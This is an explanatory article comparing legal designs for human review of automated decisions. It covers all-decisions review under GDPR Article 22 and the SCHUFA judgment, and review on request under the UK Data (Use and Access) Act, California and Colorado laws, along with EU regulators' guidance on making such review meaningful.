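# The right to human review of automated decisions: reviewing every decision or only contested ones

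## What a right to human review is, and its two main designs

A right to human review of automated decisions is a right to have a person involved when a computer makes an important decision about someone, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, offer a job or close an account. The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed some form of it. According to *The right to human decision*, a study of the right's law and ethics, these and the others it lists have jurisdiction over most of the world's population.

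The right comes in two main designs. In all-decisions review, a human must take part in every covered decision before it takes effect. In contested-decisions review, the machine's decision stands unless the affected person asks a human to review it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, contains both.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for an €8,000 bank loan. The bank's scoring program estimates how likely she is to repay, and her score falls just below the cut-off. The score is wrong because the program counted a debt she paid off last year.

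Under all-decisions review, the score goes to a loan officer before the applicant hears anything. The officer opens the file, weighs the score along with whatever else the bank knows, and makes the decision to grant or refuse the loan. The bank has to start this review for every applicant, including the many whose scores were right, so she gets hers even if she does nothing after sending the form. The officer may still miss the mistake, because the officer is looking at the same record as the program, including the old debt, and may never ask her about it.

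Under contested-decisions review, the program refuses her, and she sees the refusal on her screen a few seconds later. It has already taken effect, and no human has seen her application. A human reviews the decision only if she asks, and to do that she has to find out that a program decided, learn that she can object, and explain what went wrong. If she does all that, the reviewer will have her proof of repayment, which the loan officer probably lacked when reviewing every decision. If she does nothing, the refusal stands and nobody at the bank looks at it.

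European regulators drew a similar distinction in their draft guidance on the GDPR. In their example, either a human decides on a loan with the help of a machine-made profile, or an algorithm decides and the system delivers the answer automatically. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, quoted this example in its comments on the draft. The group thought the distinction was less clear than it looked, because people shape even purely automated processing and a human who decides can also be influenced.

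The European Commission later described both designs in a 2020 white paper on AI. According to *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022), the Commission's example of prior human review was the refusal of social security benefits, which only a human should decide, and its example of review afterwards was the refusal of a credit card. The Commission wanted the degree of human involvement to depend on a system's purpose and its possible effects on people.

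### What the terms mean

In the loan example, the bank is the controller, which in data protection law means the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A software firm that only processes the data on the bank's behalf is a processor. Under the GDPR, the controller must provide a human reviewer on request, so the bank cannot send the applicant to the software firm instead.

A significant decision is one with legal effects on a person, or with effects of similar weight. Legal effects, which change or settle someone's rights or duties, are easier to identify. For effects of similar weight, Bygrave (2000) argued in *Minding the machine*, an analysis of the GDPR's predecessor, that a decision must be adverse to count as significant, meaning roughly that it refuses, reduces or takes away something the person wants or has. In his view, many adverse decisions are still too trivial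 to count. The Commission thought that posting a brochure to a computer-selected list of people was not significant. A decision can be significant even if it leaves everything as it was, as when a psychometric test screens out every applicant for a job.

A solely automated decision is one that an organisation takes with no meaningful human involvement. The term can cover decisions in which people played some part, because people write the programs and a stricter reading would leave the rule with no practical effect. Bygrave proposed a more workable test, which is whether anyone actively assessed the machine's result before it became the decision. The final version of the regulators' guidance, from 2018, is similar. Under it, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles and has no actual influence on the outcome, regardless of who signs the decision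 letter.

For human involvement to be meaningful, the person must have the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, turned this into something an organisation can check in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. In one of its examples, a prison officer handles a parole file containing a computer's prediction of reoffending but can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's presence adds nothing. In another, a reviewer must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, and would have to read about 21 pages a minute. The AEPD also asks whether the reviewer is independent, because an employer that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it. It also asks whether the reviewer can step in before the decision takes effect, which may be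 impossible when the decision is about boarding a flight.

This threshold determines which design an organisation is really running. If the bank's loan officers simply approve whatever the program proposes, the decisions are solely automated in law, even though the bank officially has a person review every one.

### Article 22 of the GDPR, paragraph by paragraph

As adopted, Article 22 of the European Union's GDPR (formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) contains both designs. Courts have since interpreted the article, and the Commission has proposed amending it.

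Paragraph 1 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A controller can comply only by involving a human in each such decision, so the paragraph amounts to all-decisions review. Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

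A "right not to be subject" to a decision could mean a ban that binds every controller from the start, or an entitlement that takes effect only when someone invokes it. On the second reading, even paragraph 1 would be a form of review on request. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, the regulators and most legal scholars read the right as a ban, and two Dutch courts have followed them, while a few scholars disagree.

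Paragraph 2 then lifts the ban in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision, and that law also lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Some lawyers have compared the article to Swiss cheese because of these holes. Our bank would probably try to use one of them by arguing that automated scoring is necessary for the loan contract or by asking the applicant to consent when she fills in the form.

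If the controller can rely on contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires it to provide at least a right to human intervention, a right to express one's point of view and a right to contest the decision. This is the design in which a human reviews only contested decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert regard the right to contest as the most important of the three, and human intervention as the means of making it effective. They also find that regulators say someone who reviews a decision on request should consider any further information supplied by the person it affects, but don't ask this of a human who takes part before the decision is made.

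*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that if the three rights are separable, someone could contest a decision without invoking the right to human intervention, and the controller could then issue a new decision with no human involved. An applicant would therefore be wise to invoke both rights. A legislator who wants a human to hear every challenge should write that into the right to contest.

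Paragraph 3 does not apply to decisions that a law authorises. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures", which the GDPR does not list. Recital 71 says the safeguards should include human intervention "in any case", but recitals help interpret the law and are not binding as articles are. Member states have adopted different rules, so whether a person can get human review of a tax return rejected by a machine under such a law depends on the country. The Irish Data Protection Commission's page for the public, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, does not make this distinction clear. It says the safeguards for all three exceptions "may include" human intervention, although those for the contract and consent exceptions must include it.

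Paragraph 4 tightens the exceptions for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Automated decisions may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or there is a substantial public interest with a basis in law. In either case, the controller needs suitable safeguards.

Read as a whole, Article 22 offers its two designs as alternatives. If a loan officer has properly considered an application, the applicant has received what paragraph 1 promises and has no right under paragraph 3 to contest the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert note that a controller can avoid the duties attached to automated decisions, including certain duties to inform people, by adding a human to the process. Regulators respond that the human must play a real part in the decision.

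### Where the rule came from

Bygrave traces the idea of a right to human review to a French data law of January 1978, whose final text is the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that appraises human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile in similar decisions, but not as the only basis. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and to contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them, but it did not specify that a human would hear the challenge.

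Portugal and Spain passed related rules in the early 1990s, while the European Commission drafted one for the whole Community. In papers from 1990 and 1992, the Commission worried that people would lose their influence over decisions if institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone, and that a computer's output would look so objective that officials would stop exercising judgement.

The 1992 draft covered only adverse decisions, which the Commission illustrated with the example of a loan. A lender could approve applicants on an automatic score alone. If the score was negative, the lender had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it had done a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This would have helped our applicant, because a human would have looked at her refusal without her asking, and it would have saved the bank the work of checking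 its approvals.

The version the European Union adopted in 1995, Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, dropped the word "adversely". It covered solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects if the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

Hardly anyone used the right. Bygrave early on called it a "house of cards" because it applied only if four conditions all held. For instance, the decision had to involve an evaluation of the person's character, which excluded a cash machine refusing a withdrawal because the account was empty. The contract exception rested on the assumption that people who got the contract they asked for had no complaint, but an automated loan offer might have worse terms than a fuller assessment would have produced. Member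 states could leave it to each person to exercise the right, as Norway did in its own law, or ban such decisions, as Belgium did. On Bygrave's reading, a successful objection obliged the controller only to re-examine its criteria, not to change them. Fully automated decisions were also still uncommon in 2000, which probably contributed to the low use. Two decades later, Lazcoz and de Hert described the provision as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to get around.

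The GDPR fixed some of these problems. Article 22 no longer requires that the processing evaluate personal aspects, and it lists human intervention as a minimum safeguard, whereas the directive had mentioned only arrangements for people to put their point of view. It also added consent as another exception to the ban.

### Opting out, and keeping machines out

*The right to human decision* separates the right to contest from two other forms. In an opt-out, the person chooses a human before any decision is made. A loan applicant, for example, could tick a box to have an officer decide instead of a program. Article 21 of the European Union's GDPR similarly lets people object to certain uses of their data, including profiling, but such an objection stops the processing and does not require a human to decide. The other form is exclusion, which bars machines from making a type of decision whatever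 the person wants. The French rule for courts is an example. Forteza (2018) restated it for automated assessments of personality in *Amendement No CL104*, which French deputies adopted. Exclusion goes further than all-decisions review, which lets the machine advise as long as a human decides. Both depend on being able to tell a human decision from a machine's, which *The right to human decision* predicts will get harder as hybrids of the two spread.

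### Four questions for a designer

Anyone who drafts or runs such a right has to settle four things: accuracy, cost, answerability and access.

Human review may not make decisions more accurate, since a reviewer can overturn a correct refusal or approve a wrong one. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) reports that he would replace it with a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. His objection is strong if the right is meant only to reduce mistakes, but an accurate program does not address two other concerns. The drafters of the 1990s wanted people to have a part in decisions about themselves, and Bygrave thought that being judged by a machine could, in some circumstances, be an injury to dignity in itself.

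The workload depends on whether people review every decision or only those that applicants contest. A bank that handles 50,000 applications a year would need 50,000 human reviews if it reviewed every decision. If it reviewed only contested decisions and one applicant in a hundred objected, it would need 500, although each may take longer because there is new evidence to consider.

Answerability concerns who has to account for a wrong decision. A loan officer who signs off every refusal is an obvious choice, but a poor one if the officer had no real chance to disagree. Lazcoz and de Hert think answerability is the more important reason for involving humans, because it keeps controllers responsible for what their systems do.

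Access is mainly a problem when only contested decisions are reviewed, because that design helps only those who ask. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the researcher Reuben Binns, who argues that challenging a decision takes resources that some people lack, so the safeguard may favour those who are already better off. Binns adds that nearly all the mistakes that reach a reviewer will be wrongly refused loans, because people to whom the program wrongly lent money have no reason to complain.

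## How current laws choose between the two designs

What a law requires when the affected person doesn't object shows which design it uses. If the loan applicant accepts her refusal without objecting, a law that uses all-decisions review will still have required someone at the bank to take part before the refusal went out. Under a law that uses contested-decisions review, the refusal stands and nobody has to look at it.

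The name of a right doesn't reliably show which design a law uses. A "right to obtain human intervention" gives a review only to people who ask for one. California's new employment law requires human involvement in every dismissal based mainly on a computer's output, though it gives employees no right to human review. The test also has to be applied to each exception separately, because a single article can use one design for its main rule and the other for its exceptions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The test shows only whether the law requires a review, not whether a human must do it or whether it will be done well. Brazil, for example, has not required the reviewer to be human since a presidential veto.

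### Whether Article 22(1) is a ban

Article 22(1), the GDPR's central rule on automated decisions, can be read as a ban or as a right that people have to invoke. Whether people who don't ask for human review still get it depends on which reading is correct. *The right to object to automated individual decisions*, a 2021 article by the legal scholar Luca Tosoni, defends the second reading, under which an applicant has to ask for human review to get it.

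Several features of the text support this reading. The paragraph speaks of a "right", and it sits in a chapter of rights that people mostly use by making a request, such as access to their data or its deletion. The EU's legislators could also have written an explicit ban, as they did in the directive on police use of personal data, which they adopted together with the GDPR. That directive requires member states to ensure that such decisions are "prohibited" unless a law authorises them.

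The data protection regulators, who read the paragraph as a ban, relied partly on Recital 71, which says that solely automated decisions "should be allowed" in certain cases. That wording makes little sense if controllers may take such decisions anyway. The consent exception also supports a ban, because a bank that could automate its decisions until somebody objected would have no reason to ask for explicit consent first. This argument is hard to answer on Tosoni's reading, whereas the word "right" is compatible with a ban, since a ban can easily be phrased as a right not to suffer something.

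### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the regulators on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting how likely people are to repay.

A bank refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only passed information to lenders, who made the decisions. When the data protection authority of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and that court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

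The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases because of a poor score. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation of its method, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know the method.

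On the older dispute, the Court described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which a person does not have to invoke individually. This remark is in the Court's reasoning, not in its formal answer, which concerned scores. But the Court relied on it when it told the Wiesbaden court that SCHUFA would breach the ban if German law contained no valid exception for scoring. A decision that breaches the ban is therefore unlawful even if the applicant never objects.

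The judgment also changes the stage at which human involvement counts. Suppose our bank buys its scores from an agency, and a loan officer signs each refusal. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the agency has already made the decision, without human involvement, before the file reaches the bank. The agency then needs its own exception. It usually has no contract with the applicant, but it may be able to rely on the bank's, because Article 22(2) refers to a contract with "a data controller".

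The Court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for its ruling to apply. The ruling clearly covers a lender that refuses 98 of every 100 people below the cut-off, but probably not one that treats the score as one factor among many and often departs from it. Lenders can check their own records to see which they resemble.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. The proposal replaced the opening "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision with a list of conditions under which a controller may take one. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

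The change to the opening wording has a limited effect on applicants who do not contest a decision. The Commission's text still allowed fully automated decisions only under one of the three existing conditions: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. In every other case, a human would still have had to take part.

The Commission's change to the contract exception matters more. At present, a bank that relies on this exception must show that automated decisions are necessary for the contract. On a strict reading, they are not necessary if a loan officer could do the same work. Under the regulators' guidance, automation may still be necessary when the volume is too high, for instance if an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications and cannot realistically sift them by hand. The Commission wanted to make it irrelevant whether a human could have made the decision. Almost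 any lender could then use the exception, and a human would review only the decisions its applicants contested, instead of all of them. Applicants who asked would still have the three rights in paragraph 3.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the European Union, first seemed to reject the rewrite. On 20 February 2026, the Council presidency circulated a compromise draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the EDRi network welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22. In March, EDRi wrote in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal to weaken the article was gone.

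Later drafts kept part of the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that the May text restored, in Recital 38, the right not to be subject to automated decisions. But both the May text (Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026) and the draft negotiating mandate of 22 June (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) followed the Commission on the contract exception, which the same recital covers. A controller would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one, but it would not have to consider whether a human, such as a loan officer, would be less intrusive. The recital would not be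 binding, but a court deciding what "necessary" means would probably give it weight.

The member states did not adopt the June draft. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from AAVIT, a Czech association that had campaigned for a delay. The member states agreed a position on 21 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. The June wording therefore only hints at the Council's position, and anyone advising a client on the reform should compare it with Article 22 and Recital 38 in the agreed text, document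 ST 14756/26.

The European Parliament has not settled its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees negotiated a joint draft report in June. The draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027, and the two institutions can begin negotiating a common text only after that. Until they adopt one, Article 22 still applies as it has since 2018, and the Court's interpretation of it in SCHUFA stands.

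### A separate right for borrowers

Borrowers in the EU have a second route to human review under the new Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, so it would cover our applicant's €8,000 loan.

Article 18 of the directive applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. A bank can avoid the GDPR's duty to review contested decisions by having a loan officer properly consider each application, but under the directive the applicant can still ask for human intervention if a program contributed to the assessment. That intervention consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance for the applicant to give her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

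The lender must tell a refused applicant that it used automated processing and that she can have a human assess her case. If she doesn't understand the notice or doesn't act on it, the refusal stands, so the directive requires review only of contested decisions. It does give more applicants the right to a review than the GDPR does. It adds to the GDPR rather than replacing it, so a lender whose program decides alone still needs one of the Article 22 exceptions. An applicant in the EU can therefore have one person consider her application before the decision and another review it afterwards.

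### The United Kingdom's move to review on request

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text, including Article 22, when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D.

Article 22A keeps the GDPR's notion of a significant decision and writes the test of "no meaningful human involvement" into law. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, a controller must consider how much it relied on profiling to reach the decision. A British lender whose staff almost always follow a score must therefore ask much the same question as a German one after SCHUFA, even though that judgment does not bind British courts.

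The general ban has gone. A bank can let a program refuse a loan without first finding an exception based on contract, consent or legislation, provided that it meets the ordinary rules on personal data and has the safeguards in Article 22C. Those safeguards must:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention from the controller;
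- let the person contest it.

The bank has to supply the information unasked, but the applicant has to request the other three safeguards, and if she doesn't, the refusal stands. The UK regulator's guidance deals with how controllers should handle these requests. Unlike Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the new rule also covers decisions that a law authorises, for which the GDPR leaves the safeguards to the authorising law. So someone in Britain whose tax return is rejected by a machine has the same basic rights as a refused borrower.

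Article 22B keeps the old approach for special category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. A controller may not take a significant decision based even partly on such data solely by automated means, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data used in the decision. The second is that the processing meets the data protection test of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

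If our applicant's file includes a note about her depression and the program uses it, the bank must therefore involve a human or meet one of these conditions. If it meets one, the program may decide alone, and she has to request human review under Article 22C. A human must always take part when the decision-maker processes data on the ground of "recognised legitimate interests", a new category that includes preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people.

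#### What ministers can change

Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to make regulations on these rules, with Parliament's approval. The regulations can list cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and cases in which an effect does or does not count as similarly significant. They can also add safeguards, set out how and when controllers must provide them, and specify which measures are insufficient. They cannot amend Article 22C itself.

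Ministers can use their power over safeguards only to make the rules stricter, but they can use their power over meaningful involvement in either direction, and that power determines whether the safeguards apply at all. If ministers declared that an employee who approves scores in batches of 50 is meaningfully involved, the bank's refusals would no longer be solely automated, and Articles 22B and 22C would stop applying to them. The applicant who asks for a review would lose her right to one, while the applicant who stays silent would be no worse off, since nobody was going to review her refusal anyway. Ministers could also help applicants by declaring that batch approval is not enough. To allow only this second use, a legislator could limit the power to excluding weak forms of involvement.

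#### Police and intelligence services

Section 80 also sets separate rules for the police, which cover only adverse decisions. The police must normally offer the same four safeguards. They can withhold them where necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

This gives the silence test a third possible result. Nobody has to review the decision before it takes effect, but someone must review it afterwards, even if the person affected never learns of it. This arrangement suits cases where telling a suspect would defeat the purpose. It also shows that a legislator can have every case reviewed without delaying any decision, although mistakes will then take effect for a while.

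The intelligence services have a looser standard. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an officer could have stepped in but never did, whereas for a bank the human involvement has to be meaningful.

### California on dismissal and discipline

California chose all-decisions review for one group of workplace decisions in SB 947, which supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act. The state enacted the law on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. The governor vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, after the legislature passed it in 2025, according to *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) described the new bill as the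 first of its kind in the United States.

Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, even if the employee doesn't ask for a review. If the human cannot corroborate the decision, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

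If a warehouse's software flags a worker for dismissal because her productivity has fallen, for example, a manager has to corroborate the flag, using material such as her personnel file, her supervisor's evaluations or interviews with witnesses. If the file shows that she was on medical leave for part of the period measured, the flag is misleading and the warehouse can't dismiss her based on it.

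However, the manager doesn't have to consult any of that material to corroborate the output and can rely solely on the data that produced it. An employer could therefore comply by checking that the software added up its figures correctly. This check won't find an error in the data itself, as with the loan applicant's old debt.

The written notice that the employee receives with the decision must tell her that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom she can contact for more information. She can request a description of her own data that the system used. But the act gives her no right to have a second person reconsider the dismissal, even if the manager's check was careless. The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, combines human decisions with review on request.

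The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that right. They also narrowed the bill from "workers" to employees and dropped the duty to hand over a copy of the last 12 months of data. Once enforcers show that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system. This helps enforcers because the act does not define "primarily", and the employer is usually the only one who knows how much weight it gave the output.

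### California's privacy rules and Colorado's new law

For most other decisions, California relies on the person affected to act. Its privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decision-making under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

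A business must give notice before it uses the technology and generally has to let people opt out. It can often avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The opt-out comes before the decision and the appeal after it, but under both, a person who does nothing gets the automated decision. Many bank loans fall outside the rules because the act exempts personal data already covered by the federal financial privacy law.

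SB 947 leaves these privacy rules in place for employers. But an employer that has a qualified manager properly examine every dismissal may both satisfy SB 947 and fall outside them, because the technology no longer replaces the human.

California's privacy rules and Colorado's SB 26-189, enacted on 14 May 2026, both require prominent notice when people encounter automated decision-making technology, but Colorado grants further rights only after an adverse outcome (Morrison Foerster, 2026). SB 26-189 replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, called the state's earlier attempt "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

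Colorado's new law covers employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). It applies if an automated tool "materially influences" the decision. That is broader than the GDPR's test, since a company cannot avoid the law merely by having an employee make the final decision. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that some sectors, including creditors and insurers, have special provisions, so a Colorado lender has to check those before setting up its procedure.

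Under Colorado's new framework, a person who receives an adverse outcome can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human review and reconsider the decision. The company has to provide the review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The 2024 act instead required an appeal to allow for human review if that was technically feasible. A human can almost always read a file, so technical feasibility rarely excuses a refusal. Commercial reasonableness may excuse many refusals, especially for small decisions that cost more to review than they are worth to the company, so a decision may stand without human review even when the person contests it.

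If the company turns down a person's request, that person cannot sue under the act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that only the attorney general can enforce it. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation and adds that, until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation first. People can still bring discrimination claims under a separate state law.

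The act will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general must adopt rules on the act's disclosure requirements by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

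### The laws side by side

The newer general laws in Britain, Colorado and California (its privacy rules) leave an automated decision in place unless someone objects. Legislators have kept or introduced review of every decision where they saw a particular danger, as with dismissals in California and sensitive data in Britain. The GDPR's general ban is now unusual among these laws, and its reach in practice depends on how many controllers can use the contract exception.

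| Law | Decisions covered | What triggers human review | When the human acts | If the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | Significant decisions to which no exception applies | The decision itself | Before it takes effect | A human must already have taken part |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated significant decisions under the contract or consent exception | A request | After the decision | The decision stands |
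| GDPR, Article 22(2)(b) | Solely automated significant decisions that a law authorises | Depends on that law | Depends on that law | Depends on that law |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive (from 20 November 2026) | Credit decisions whose assessment involves automated processing | A request | After the decision | The decision stands, unless the GDPR required a human |
| UK, Article 22B | Significant decisions using special category data, if neither condition holds | The decision itself | Before it takes effect | A human must already have taken part |
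| UK, Article 22C | Solely automated significant decisions | A request | After the decision | The decision stands |
| UK, police exemption | Solely automated adverse decisions for which the police withhold the usual safeguards | Use of the exemption | As soon as reasonably practicable afterwards | A human reconsiders anyway |
| California, SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Dismissal and discipline based primarily on an automated system | The employer's reliance on the output | Before the employer uses the output | A human must already have corroborated the decision |
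| California, privacy rules (compliance by 1 January 2027) | Significant decisions in which technology replaces human decision-making | An opt-out, or an appeal if the business offers one instead | Before the decision (opt-out) or after it (appeal) | The machine decides and its decision stands |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027, unless delayed) | Consequential decisions that automated tools materially influence | A request after an adverse outcome | After the decision, if commercially reasonable | The decision stands |

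## Reviewing every decision: the reviewer's task and how it fails

A law that requires human review of every decision usually doesn't specify what the reviewer must do. The organisation has to decide what the reviewer sees and in what order, what evidence is available besides the machine's output, how long the reviewer may spend on each file, how freely they can depart from the output, and what is recorded. These choices largely determine whether the loan officer in our example notices that the applicant paid off her old debt last year.

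Two European regulators have published detailed advice on human review of automated decisions. The Dutch regulator consulted on a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and issued the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, analyses common mistakes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and turns that analysis into a list of controls in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Both regulators offer this advice as help with design, so an organisation that follows it could still lose in court.

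### Setting up the review

The loan officer can see the program's score before or after judging the file. Starting with the score is quicker and lets the officer spend most of the day on doubtful cases, such as applicants just below the cut-off. The drawback is anchoring, the tendency to judge everything by what one saw first. An officer who has just read "high risk" may take an ordinary gap in employment as confirmation. Even colour can have this effect. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a red score in a fraud program can suggest guilt where there is none.

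If the officer has to record a provisional answer before seeing the score, the bank gets an independent opinion and can see where the person and the program disagree. Researchers call this kind of enforced thinking cognitive forcing. It takes longer, and the EDPS suggests it for tasks that are not urgent. For programs that only pick out people for investigation, the Dutch regulator suggests adding people chosen at random to the list, so that the reviewer can't assume everyone on it is suspect.

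It also matters how much of the decision the program has made before the officer sees the file. The program might give a finished answer, such as "refuse", or only one input to the decision, such as an estimate of the applicant's spare income. The Dutch regulator thinks someone who only checks a finished answer tends to contribute less, though a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful.

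#### Evidence beyond the output

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks, and sometimes to contact the person concerned, so that they don't repeat the algorithm's mistakes. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, an algorithm could draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

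There are also reasons to limit the evidence an officer sees. Data protection law requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, and people may find further questions intrusive. Reading more also exposes the officer to more details that could trigger a prejudice. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that the review doesn't require. A bank could, for example, let officers ask about any entry that might change the result but hide the applicant's place of birth.

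#### Time

Neither regulator prescribes how many minutes a review should take, because a simple classification takes less time than a judgement about someone's conduct. The Dutch regulator asks about pressure, for instance whether reviewers must get through a minimum number of decisions a day. It repeated its warning about time pressure in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), when it released the final guidance. The EDPS instead proposes limiting reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other duties during review.

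Reviewers' time is expensive, so organisations are tempted to set targets that discourage careful review. Australia's welfare agency did so under Robodebt, a program that compared tax records with the income benefit recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review, as the EDPS recounts.

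#### Power to disagree, and a record of its use

Formal authority to change an outcome is of little use if reviewers get into trouble for using it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that advisers were told in the staff handbook that the system recorded every change, and that a trainer warned them the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

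Asking reviewers for reasons can discourage careless or prejudiced overrides. But if they need a reason only when they disagree with the system, agreeing becomes the easier way to finish a case. A bank can correct this by requiring a short reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and the Dutch regulator wants training to prepare reviewers for both. For decisions with especially serious effects, such as those in disciplinary proceedings, the EDPS recommends two reviewers who judge independently and a procedure for settling their disagreements.

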